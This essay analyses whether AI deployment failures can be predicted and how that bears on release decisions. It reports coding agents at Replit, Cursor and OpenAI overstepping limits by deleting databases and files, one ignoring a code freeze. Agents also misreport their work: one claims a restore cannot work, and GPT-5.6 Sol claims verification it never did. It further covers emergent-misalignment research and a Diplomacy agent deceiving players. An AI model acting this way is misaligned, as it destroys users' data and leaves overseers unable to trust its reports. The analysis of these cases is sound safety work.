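# Predicting how AI systems will fail in use, and what it means for release decisions

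## What a deployment failure is and what can be predicted about it

A deployment failure occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) system in real use behaves in a way that defeats its purpose, breaks its developer's rules or violates a reasonable user's expectations. For example, a city chatbot might give illegal business advice, or a coding assistant might delete files its user wanted to keep. Companies that build AI systems try to predict such failures before release by testing the new system and studying what went wrong with earlier ones. These predictions help them make the release decision, which is the choice to ship, fix, restrict, stage, delay or cancel a system or an update. After a damaging failure, users, regulators and courts ask whether the company should have predicted it.

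In July 2025 an AI agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database. An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as running commands on a computer, rather than only write replies. The customer, Jason Lemkin, was trying out Replit's service for building programs from plain-English instructions. Fortune (2025) reported that a code freeze was in force, meaning that neither people nor the agent should have changed the running system. The agent ran its commands anyway and wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then wrote that the restore function would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data by hand.

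Most of the detail comes from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and wrote that it "should never be possible". The agent also produced an apology and an explanation that it had panicked, but these have little value as evidence. A language model can write a fluent explanation of its behavior without reliable access to the cause, and this one had just been wrong about something much easier to check.

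### Kind, rate and instance

Whether Replit could have foreseen the failure depends on whether it needed to predict the *kind* of failure, the *rate*, or the *instance*. The kind is whether coding agents ever destroy data that their users want to keep. The rate is how often they do so, say once in a thousand working sessions or once in a million. The instance is whether the agent would do it in Lemkin's project, on that day, with that command.

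There is good reason to think Replit could have predicted this kind of failure. In a post about the deletion, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, Lemkin complained that the agent had already been "constantly ignoring code freezes". An agent that ignores freezes and can write to a live database will eventually make a damaging change during a freeze. Two months earlier, Replit's competitor OpenAI had launched its coding agent, Codex, with a more cautious design. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) explains that each agent ran in its own cloud container, a sealed-off virtual computer, with no internet access. OpenAI may not have been trying to prevent database deletions (it later gave hostile instructions hidden in outside content as one reason for the design), but it clearly knew how to keep an agent away from live systems.

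Fortune's report doesn't estimate the rate of such failures, and a single deletion isn't enough to calculate it without knowing how many sessions ended with the database intact. No known method would have predicted the instance, a deletion in Lemkin's project on that day. Masad's remedies were automatic separation of development databases (the copies programmers experiment on) from production databases (the ones customers depend on), better restore functions, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. These work without anyone predicting the instance, and knowing the kind of failure was arguably enough to justify them beforehand.

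The same kind of failure has recurred. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), the safety report published with the model, lists deleting and corrupting data among the dangers of coding agents. OpenAI explained that even an instruction like "clean the folder" can lead to commands that permanently erase files. The company had noticed that its models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made while they were working. It therefore trained the new model with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone, and built a test for this behaviour.

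*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reported in April that an agent in the coding tool Cursor had wiped a company's database in nine seconds. In September, TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* relayed an allegation that 48,000 files were lost in 103 seconds. In October, Tom's Hardware published *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. Press reports are weak evidence of how often this happens, but developers of coding agents can no longer call this kind of failure a surprise.

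### Failure, harm and misuse

*Harm* is damage to people, property or institutions. It often follows from a failure, as it did for Lemkin, but either can occur without the other.

A deployment failure can be harmless. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case in which OpenAI staff were using GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model of July 2026, for their own research. The model edited a draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, but it had done neither. A challenge from the user revealed that the script had simply assigned the expected answer. An error caught at that point may require only a correction, but it is still a deployment failure and a useful warning, because the user may not challenge the next false claim.

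*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) gives a scheduling tool at Starbucks as an example of harm without failure. The tool matched shifts to predicted customer traffic, as the company wanted, so it would have passed a test against its specification. But workers' schedules changed constantly and at short notice, and their weekly hours varied dramatically. Many could no longer plan their finances or their lives outside work.

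*Misuse* is using a system to do harm against its developer's intentions. In one of Hoffmann's examples, users of the forum 4chan made hateful and violent recordings in celebrities' voices with speech software from the company ElevenLabs. The software worked as it does for any customer. Its compliance also counts as a failure only if the developer's rules required it to refuse.

Hoffmann sorted a random sample of 200 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses, and linked 89 of them to AI failures, more than to any other cause but fewer than half of the sample. These proportions may reflect news coverage as much as AI itself, because the database relies on press reports, which Hoffmann acknowledges favour attention-grabbing incidents.

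Failures also differ in how bad they are, and an average can conceal this. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, object that ordinary accuracy scores treat a formatting slip and a deleted file alike. They score an agent's safety as

safety = 1 − (share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule) × (average severity of those breaches),

where a minor breach counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a grave one 1. Even this has a blind spot. An agent that commits minor breaches in 8% of tasks scores 1 − 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.98. An agent that does something grave in 2% of tasks scores 1 − 0.02 × 1, which is also 0.98, and few people would hand it their database. Rabanser and colleagues see the general danger: they keep safety out of their overall reliability score, so that good behaviour on most tasks cannot hide a rare disaster.

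### Foreseeable and forecast

A failure is *foreseeable* if a competent developer could have expected that kind of failure using knowledge available at the time. This is a judgment, usually made afterwards, and people can reasonably dispute it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which argues for research into anticipating where AI systems will work, sets a stricter standard. It bases liability on whether "any available and conceivable diligent method" could have predicted the harm, regardless of what the designers foresaw. This would hold liable both a developer who never looked for the failure and, more harshly it seems, one who looked competently but missed what a better method might have found.

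The same paper distinguishes anticipating a failure from explaining it. When a delivery robot fails to bring a parcel, an engineer may be able to explain the fault fully the next day even though they had no way to anticipate it. A convincing explanation afterwards is therefore poor evidence that the failure was foreseeable.

A *forecast* is a stated estimate of how often a failure will occur, which others can check after release. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy. To get this number, OpenAI took users' conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and used an automatic grader to count the violations. The company calls this deployment simulation. Records of use can show that such a forecast is wrong, which makes it more useful than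 saying that harassment is "possible", a claim no record could refute. However, OpenAI could not fairly compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened, because it had changed its simulation method in the meantime.

### From training to release, and after

Modern models usually go through similar stages on their way to the public. The developer trains the model on a very large body of text and other data, then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards desired behaviour, to teach it to reason and follow rules. Next, the developer evaluates the model before release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) lists targeted tests and red-teaming, in which people or programs attack the model to find its weaknesses, and adds simulated deployment. The developer may also run a limited trial with a preview version. After wide release, the developer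 monitors use and then either updates the model or performs a rollback, withdrawing the released version and restoring the earlier one.

A developer's staff often use a model before the public does, on long tasks and with wide access, and failures during this use are deployment failures too. In one case, a user inside OpenAI authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. The model could not find them under the names it had, so it chose three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might have been lost.

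In both OpenAI's simulations and its monitoring of staff use, the new model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would not anticipate and would strongly object to. The company judged the absolute rate low, advised users to supervise the agent on long tasks, and released the model on July 9, 2026. OpenAI had already reported in the card for an earlier preview that the model was more likely to go beyond what users intended.

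Within days, users reported deletions. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports, among other cases, that the agent cleared a database's tables by running destructive tests, and that the investor Matt Shumer lost nearly all the files on his Mac after giving the agent full access. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) classes the episode as an incident because the harm had actually occurred. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux referred to "a handful of reports" and said the deletions usually happened when the user had switched on full access and was running the agent without a sandbox, the barrier that confines it to one part of the machine. In these cases, he said, the model tried to redefine the location of the home folder for temporary use and deleted the real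 one by mistake.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI said that this happens extremely rarely and should not happen at all. Both claims can be true, but a low rate doesn't mean that this kind of failure was unforeseeable, and OpenAI had already published a description of it. OpenAI lacked a good estimate of how often the failure would occur among the public. It acknowledged this in the card, where it warned against treating staff use as a direct measure of safety outside the company because of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a developer tested a system on and those the system receives in use.

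An update starts the sequence again. On August 6, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, while Codex users stayed on the July version, according to its safety report on the update, *GPT-5.6* (2026). The same product name then covered two models, and a failure rate measured on the July model did not necessarily hold for the August one. Failure rates also change between model generations. In its card for a later model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office work.

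A developer makes a release decision each time it widens access to a system or updates it. It can ship the system as it is, or fix it first, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-5.3-Codex to leave users' edits alone. It can restrict what the system may do or who may use it. It can widen access in stages, with a check before each one, as OpenAI did when it launched Codex in the cloud with no network access and later let users enable it for individual projects. It can also delay or cancel the release. Developers often combine these options, and the choice depends on their benefits and drawbacks as well as on predictions. Restrictions protect users only while they are on, and the GPT-5.6 deletions mostly happened where users had turned the protections off, so the developer also has to decide which protections users can turn off.

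### Why "predictable" has no single answer

If OpenAI's harassment forecast is accurate and violations occur independently of one another, the company should expect eight or nine violations in 100,000 turns. The chance of seeing none is about e^(−8.6), or roughly 1 in 5,400, so the failure is practically certain to occur. But the chance that any given turn is a violation is only about 1 in 11,600. Someone who predicted "no violation" every time would be right on more than 99.99% of turns but would miss every violation. Someone who knows only the rate can therefore predict that the failure will occur and about how often, but not on which turns.

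How much anyone can improve on that depends on the system. Suppose two agents each succeed in half of their attempts, but one always succeeds on the same half of the tasks and always fails on the rest, while the other has even odds on every task. To tell such agents apart, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, compute (2p − 1)² from the share of successes p, and average the results over the tasks. The consistent agent scores 1 and the erratic agent scores 0, although their failure rates are identical. Users of the consistent agent can learn which tasks not to give it, whereas users of the erratic agent have to check all of its work.

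*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six imaginary self-driving systems, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. The failures of one can be predicted well from how winding the road is, and those of another from fog. For two others, no simple pattern in either factor predicts the failures. A passenger who knows only the average cannot tell which of these systems is driving the car.

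Sottiaux's description of the GPT-5.6 deletions gives users some of this more specific knowledge by identifying the settings in which most of the reported cases occurred, but it came after the files had been deleted. Even with it, nobody could tell a user in full-access mode which command would go wrong. Whether better methods could ever do so depends partly on what can be predicted in principle.

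## Are AI failures unpredictable in principle?

Some researchers argue that nobody can fully predict what an advanced AI system will do, however carefully they test it. If they are right, a developer could sometimes truthfully say after a failure that nobody could have predicted it. The arguments come from the theory of computation, the study of industrial accidents and experiments on language models. Most are sound within their scope. Nearly all show limits on predicting particular instances of failure, and some show limits on predicting the rate of failure. Only a few give any reason to think that a competent developer could fail to anticipate the kind of failure.

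### Rice's theorem and the universal checker

No program can correctly report, for every possible AI system, whether that system will ever do some forbidden thing. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. It shows that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine in finite time, for every program, whether the program has that property.

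The proof shows that such a checker would solve a problem that Alan Turing had proved unsolvable in 1936. Suppose someone had a checker for the property "sometimes outputs a command to delete the database". For any program A and input i, they could write a new program T that ignores its own input, runs A on i, discards the result and then outputs the delete command. T outputs the command if A eventually stops, but never reaches that step if A runs forever. Applying the checker to T would therefore show whether A stops on i. No algorithm can do this for every program and input, so the checker cannot exist.

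Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply Rice's theorem to whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given standard for its outputs. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes the same case for a hypothetical general AI that can run any computation and may face an unlimited range of situations. Safety depends on what a system does rather than how its code looks, so it is the kind of property Rice's theorem covers. The paper also argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any logical framework rich enough to reason about such a system must include ordinary arithmetic, so a verifier using that framework will either fail to certify some safe systems or, if the framework contradicts itself, issue false certificates.

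Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for arbitrary programs, but a developer making a release decision needs to know about only one program. Programmers often prove facts about particular programs, usually by writing the programs in a restricted form that makes the proof possible. Melo and colleagues themselves point out that developers could build a whole family of provably aligned systems from a finite set of proven operations, and they recommend designing the guarantee into a system from the start.

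That is little help with today's large language models, which nobody builds from proven parts. However, the theorem is about unbounded machines, and a model with fixed limits on the length of its inputs and outputs is bounded. In principle, someone could check such a model by trying every input, so the obstacle is the size of the search rather than undecidability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes), there are 10^5000 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, far too many to try.

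A developer who can't be certain how a model will behave can still estimate how often it will fail. Suppose a model fails in 1% of conversations, and the developer checks 10,000 conversations drawn at random from real use. The estimate has a standard error of √(0.01 × 0.99 / 10,000), or about 0.1 percentage points, so it will fall between 0.8% and 1.2% about 95% of the time. The developer doesn't need to understand the program, but the sample must resemble real use. OpenAI's harassment forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was an estimate of this sort. Rice's theorem rules out a universal test that could certify that a failure will never occur, but it doesn't prevent developers from forecasting a rate or naming a kind of failure.

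### Systems smarter than their developers

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) cites Rice's theorem, but his main argument is about intelligence. He claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict what specific actions" a smarter-than-human system will take, even if they know its goals. His proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence (a system smarter than any person), they could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the system. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence.

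For example, the developers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, did not know which move it would choose on each turn. If they had, they could have played as well as it did.

The proof has two weaknesses. First, someone could predict a system's decisions by running a copy of it, without becoming any smarter. Second, the proof is about predicting all of a system's decisions, while a safety engineer cares mainly about the harmful ones. These are often blunders, like the Replit deletion, that people can expect without superhuman intelligence.

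Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance, and that people can usually predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps. Deep Blue's developers, for example, could predict that it would try to win. He also cites the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied processes that nobody can predict in full detail without running them step by step. They found that some of these processes become predictable at a coarser level of description. Yampolskiy's argument is therefore about predicting a system's individual actions. He concludes that perfectly safe AI is impossible but that developers can still make AI safer, because they can predict some things about the systems they design.

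### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some industrial systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. These systems have *interactive complexity*, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily understand. They also have *tight coupling*, meaning that a change in one part quickly forces changes in others, leaving little slack or time for anyone to step in. Small faults in such systems can combine unexpectedly and spread before the operators work out what is happening.

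Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, apply this theory to AI. They argue that giving AI a broader role in a system makes the system harder to understand and so more prone to such accidents. One of their examples is the controllers engineers were adopting in the 1970s and 1980s that adapted to the machinery they ran. Some worked smoothly for a long time, suddenly began to oscillate, and then settled down again. During the smooth period, the controller's input varied too little to keep its model of the machinery accurate, so its estimates drifted. The oscillation then supplied enough information to correct them. This "bursting" occurred only on real machinery, and Williams and Yampolskiy write that designers had no way of predicting it.

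Other researchers have studied organisations that run hazardous systems for long periods without major accidents. According to high reliability theory, these organisations succeed through redundancy, continuous training, a culture of vigilance, and local decision-making guided by shared goals. Shrivastava and colleagues, whose work Williams and Yampolskiy describe, reconcile this theory with Perrow's by considering time. An accident with a fixed chance each year will happen eventually, but perhaps long after the system has gone out of use. Over 50 years, the risk is about 0.5% if the annual chance is 1 in 10,000, and over 99% if it is 1 in 10. Perrow's theory makes both accidents inevitable, but a regulator would treat them very differently.

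This reply works less well for AI than for a power station, because a popular AI system is used so many times each day. A combination of faults that occurs once in a million sessions will occur about once a day in a service with a million daily sessions. Reliable organisations can also become less reliable. Shrivastava and colleagues argue that a good safety record makes staff complacent, and that they gradually drift away from written procedures. This leaves them badly prepared, on the same account, when an emergency requires every part of the system to work closely together again.

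Perrow's theory implies that nobody can predict which combination of faults will cause an accident, but it also helps people predict which systems are likely to have one. Williams and Yampolskiy use it this way, looking for dangerous properties in a system before it fails instead of searching for a root cause afterwards. Replit's agent, for example, was tightly coupled to its customer's live database, and the remedy of separating databases loosens that coupling.

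### Models that differ only in use

Developers usually judge a model by its score on test data they kept out of training. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed that the same training process can produce many models that score equally well on such a test but behave differently in use. They call such a process *underspecified*.

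They illustrate the problem with a simple model of an epidemic. Let β be the rate at which an infected person infects others and γ the rate at which infected people recover. Early in the epidemic, cases grow at a rate of roughly β − γ, so only the difference can be estimated from early data. Suppose β is 0.5 per day and γ is 0.3. About 9% of the population will be infected at the peak. If β is 0.3 and γ is 0.1, the peak is about 30%, but the early growth rate is 0.2 in both cases. Someone who has seen only the early cases cannot tell which of the two epidemics is coming.

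D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in working AI systems. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, a number that sets things such as the model's starting values. The copies had nearly identical scores on the standard test, but their scores varied much more on blurred, pixelated or otherwise degraded images. The scores of models that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina also diverged on images from a type of camera not used for their training data.

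Language models show similar variation. Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI, told the podcast AXRP (2025) that changing only the order of the training data sometimes produced significantly different results in experiments on whether models can recognise their own hidden behaviours.

Underspecification mainly affects predictions of how often a system will fail. A low failure rate in testing does not guarantee a low rate under different conditions, even if another model trained the same way did well under them. But developers can measure much of this variation by training several copies and testing them under the conditions they expect in use, as D'Amour and colleagues recommend. They can also search for failures deliberately. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an experiment in which Uesato and colleagues disturbed a learning agent in ways designed to make it fail, which exposed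 failures that random disturbances would almost never have revealed. Both methods still depend on someone thinking of the right conditions, so a developer who never asks whether clinics use different cameras will not test for that.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

Larger models can sometimes do things that smaller ones cannot, and new abilities bring new ways to fail and new opportunities for misuse. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out that specific abilities can appear abruptly, even though a model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as its developer adds data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). For example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right. A version with 13 billion parameters got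 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of such cases. It defines an ability as *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), by the legal scholar Kolt, compares these jumps to water freezing at a critical temperature. Kolt adds that developers observe only the abilities they test for. For instance, an agent trained to play the strategy game Diplomacy unexpectedly learned to deceive its human opponents.

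Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting an L-token answer fully correct is p^L. For a ten-token answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 increases this chance from 0.1% to 2.8%, which is easy to overlook, but raising p from 0.7 to 0.95 increases it to 60%, which looks like a new ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, the jumps they examined largely became smooth curves. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

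This helps a forecaster, who can track p in small models and estimate when whole answers will start to come out right. It is less reassuring for everyone else, because someone who gives an agent a ten-step task needs all ten steps to succeed, and that success rate does rise sharply. The agent's usefulness to a criminal with a ten-step plan also rises sharply.

By 2025 much of the dispute had shifted from whether the jumps are real to how well anyone can forecast performance on a particular task. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that performance followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. Changing the scoring rule therefore doesn't make every ability predictable.

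The sudden appearance of new abilities is one of the better reasons to think a developer could miss a kind of failure, but it applies mainly before training. By the time of the release decision, the developer can test the new model directly instead of extrapolating from smaller ones. The remaining danger, which Kolt describes, is that nobody thinks to test for the new ability.

### A result that experts did not expect

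Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported one such unsuspected failure in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's stronger models, which means they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised dataset. Its 6,000 examples showed an assistant giving users code with security flaws without telling them. The resulting model was *misaligned*, or at odds with its developers' intentions, on subjects unrelated to code. When the researchers asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes listed leading Nazis. It also suggested that a bored user take a large dose of sleeping pills.

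The model gave misaligned answers 6% of the time on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance, and 20% of the time on eight questions they selected for closer study. Evans, the paper's senior author, told AXRP that the original GPT-4o gave essentially no misaligned answers in thousands of samples. A model trained on secure code gave them only 1% or 2% of the time. The effect also mostly disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance to study it in a class.

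Before releasing the paper, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the result. Evans described the method in a thread reproduced in the blog post *On Emergent Misalignment*. Respondents read a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and judged how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the references to Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans later told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he knew of no earlier theory that had predicted the effect.

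Asking for predictions first was a sensible precaution, because some people on Twitter called the result obvious after publication. One commentator who said he had predicted it admitted he was surprised anyway. But the survey is modest evidence, since Evans called it "a little survey" and summarised the answers in words, without giving the number of respondents or their ratings.

Expert surprise also does not show that a failure was unpredictable in principle. The team found the effect by accident. They had trained models on insecure code for a different project, asked the models to rate their own alignment and noticed that the scores were low. Evans told AXRP that he did not think the effect had been hard to discover and that it might have been present in the original GPT-4, but it seems that nobody had looked for it.

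Researchers have since begun to predict such effects. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) introduces a benchmark that covers 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of failure. For each combination, a forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning will significantly increase that failure. The paper's own forecaster scored well above chance without access to the model. However, the 16 kinds came from earlier research, so the forecaster was estimating the chances of failures that people had already discovered. A similar list made in 2024 would not have included emergent misalignment.

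Failure rates measured in one model are still hard to apply to another. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models (ones anyone can download). It was more severe in larger models, and stopping fine-tuning early mostly prevented it.

Whether a developer could have foreseen a failure therefore depends on what was known at the time. A competent developer could hardly have been expected to anticipate this kind of failure before Betley and colleagues discovered it, but since 2025 developers have had no such excuse. Even so, they can miss a known kind of failure. In the same interview with 80,000 Hours, Evans described "helpful-only" models at Anthropic, which the company trains to answer even harmful requests so that it can measure their dangerous abilities. Anthropic's staff were using these models internally without realising that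 the models had become somewhat misaligned. The problem came to light in 2026, well after the paper had shown how training on one bad behaviour can lead to others.

### Black swans and faulty products

Kolt extends the argument from surprising experiments to disasters. The writer Nassim Taleb popularised the term *black swan* for an event that has an extreme impact, is hard to predict and seems easy to explain afterwards. Kolt argues that AI will produce "algorithmic black swans" because technical progress is hard to predict and AI systems interact with complicated institutions. For example, an AI system for managing farms might cause large-scale crop failures, or someone might use a drug-discovery tool to design chemical weapons.

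The argument depends heavily on what one is trying to predict. Now that Kolt has described an AI-caused crop failure, that kind of disaster is no longer unforeseen, though its likelihood, timing and severity remain unknown. Similarly, epidemiologists had warned of a serious pandemic for years before Covid-19, one of Kolt's historical examples, although nobody could have said when it would happen. There may also be disasters that nobody has imagined, but a developer can't claim that a particular failure was one of them merely because it was severe.

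*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that public debate too readily assumes that AI products work, when many harmful systems don't do what their makers claim. Some developers attempt impossible tasks, such as identifying criminals from their faces. Others make design mistakes, leave out basic safety features or exaggerate what their products can do. On this view, talk of mysterious and surprising AI hides ordinary defects that standard testing and consumer protection could address.

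A paper co-written by one of the leading proponents of unpredictability gives good evidence that people could have foreseen many AI failures. In *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) call a failure accidental if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it and negligent if somebody could have, and they classify many of their real cases as negligent. For example, traffic cameras in New Orleans ticketed parked cars for speeding. A facial recognition system in China mistook a photograph on the side of a bus for the woman it showed, and publicly shamed her as a jaywalker. A robot in a car factory grabbed a worker instead of a part and crushed him to death.

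Scott and Yampolskiy picked these cases as illustrations, so we can't use them to estimate what proportion of all failures are negligent. They also admit that their labels are partly subjective. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users, posted racist messages. They label this failure accidental, but other people might well disagree.

Raji and colleagues' view is compatible with most of the arguments for unpredictability. Nobody could have predicted which parked car a speed camera would ticket next, but anyone designing the camera should have thought to test it on parked cars. A developer that calls such a failure unpredictable is right about the particular case, but people are asking whether the developer could have foreseen that kind of failure.

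### Unpredictability as a reason for caution

Some developers defend releasing systems to learn how they fail, because certain failures appear only in real use. Bursting supports their argument because it occurred only when a controller was running real machinery, and delaying release longer would not have revealed it. But if nobody can tell what a system will do, that is also a reason to limit how many people it can affect while its developer finds out.

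Suppose an agent does serious damage in 1 session out of 10,000, and its developer doesn't know this. A trial of 30,000 sessions has about a 95% chance of revealing the problem, and would cause about three damaging failures on average. If the developer instead opens the agent to everyone and it runs 30 million sessions on the first day, the chance of revealing the problem rises only from 95% to almost 100%, but about 3,000 sessions go wrong.

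Small trials are unlikely to find much rarer failures, such as those with a rate of 1 in 10 million, so the case for learning from wide use is stronger. The release decision then depends heavily on what the failure does. A developer can apologise for a rude reply and correct the model, but if the model deletes a customer's only copy of a database, an update won't restore it.

Kolt proposes that regulators give more weight to worst-case outcomes in cost-benefit analyses of AI rules. He also recommends using a variety of regulatory strategies and continually testing new ones, much as governments prepare for pandemics and financial crises without knowing when they will come. This advice is most persuasive when the harm would be irreversible and nobody has a good estimate of how often it would occur. It is less useful as a general rule, because people can imagine a terrible outcome for almost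 any product, and delay has drawbacks too.

Limits on what a system can access, such as Codex's sealed container, are easier to justify because they reduce the damage even from failures that nobody predicted. A developer that believes its agent is inherently unpredictable has a strong reason to build in such limits before release, and little excuse for omitting them.

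## Which harms research has already identified

Many AI products fail in ways that researchers had described, and often measured, years earlier. A developer can learn about most of these failures before building anything. Taxonomies sort possible harms into categories, incident databases collect harms that have already happened, and individual studies measure particular harms in detail.

Suppose a company is planning an AI assistant that looks up case law for lawyers. The company wants to know what has gone wrong with similar systems and what researchers expect to go wrong with future ones.

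### Taxonomies of harm

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) described 21 risks in six areas a year before ChatGPT came out. Most of the team worked at the AI company DeepMind. The paper marked each risk as observed or anticipated. It classed harm from false medical or legal information as observed, and noted that the problem was well documented and needed a mitigation strategy.

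Weidinger and colleagues also explained why language models produce false statements. A model learns which words are likely to follow others, and a likely sentence need not be true. Even a model trained only on true sentences, such as "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat", may assign a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat", even if Leila has no cat. They concluded that making models larger would not fully solve the problem. So a company planning a legal assistant in 2021 had good reason to expect invented law, even from better models than those available at the time.

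The list deliberately leaves out risks that depend on a specific application, on combining language with images, or on abilities several years away. Someone building a coding agent would probably have found little in it about agents deleting databases.

In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) looked at algorithms in general, starting from the people affected. They reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms into five themes. Representational harms demean or stereotype a group, allocative harms deny people resources or opportunities, and quality-of-service harms arise when a system works worse for some people than for others. Interpersonal harms, such as harassment, damage relations between people, and societal harms affect whole communities or institutions. Using these themes, the company might ask whether its assistant serves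 lawyers who write in a second language as well as it serves everyone else, which it could easily miss if it looked only for faults in the model.

Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that a taxonomy can draw attention to some problems at the expense of others. Their own search terms included "allocative harm" and "representational harm" because those ideas dominated the field, so the harms that researchers already discussed most were the most likely to enter their taxonomy.

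Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, combined many such lists into one database, the MIT AI Risk Repository. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. The first version, released in August 2024, had about 770 risks from 43 frameworks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). Users can filter the entries by subject, using seven domains and 24 subdomains. They can also filter by whether a person or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment.

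The total of 1,725 entries overstates the number of separate dangers because many of them overlap. Researchers use different names for the same problem and the same name for different problems, which is partly why Slattery and colleagues built the repository. "Privacy", for instance, can mean that a model doesn't leak its training data or that citizens are free from government surveillance. Coverage of some newer subjects is thin, with only 7% of the frameworks including risks from AI systems interacting with one another.

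### Records of past incidents

In mid-November 2026, the newest entry in the AI Incident Database was number 1828. A year earlier, Hoffmann had reported just over 1,200 incidents in the database. Neither figure is an exact count of harms, because a single entry can cover several related events.

A monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, more than ten times as many. Much of the gap comes from differences in method. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) excluded the monitor because software compiles it and because it defines an incident more broadly.

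The smaller database contains many incidents relevant to the company planning the legal assistant. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries added to the database from May to July 2026. Of these, 19 concern errors in court filings, journalism, policy papers and other formal records. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reportedly filed an emergency bankruptcy motion containing AI-generated legal errors. In another case, false quotations reportedly came from Westlaw CoCounsel, a product made for legal work, so the company can't assume that a specialist tool avoids the problem.

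### How well the lists match events

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the risks that developers and researchers describe with the harms that reach the news. It took the developers' descriptions from model cards, which describe a model and its limitations, on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models. Of the roughly 460,000 cards on the site in July 2024, only 64,116 had a section on risks. About 85% of those sections had no real content, nearly always because the developer had left the template's request for information unanswered.

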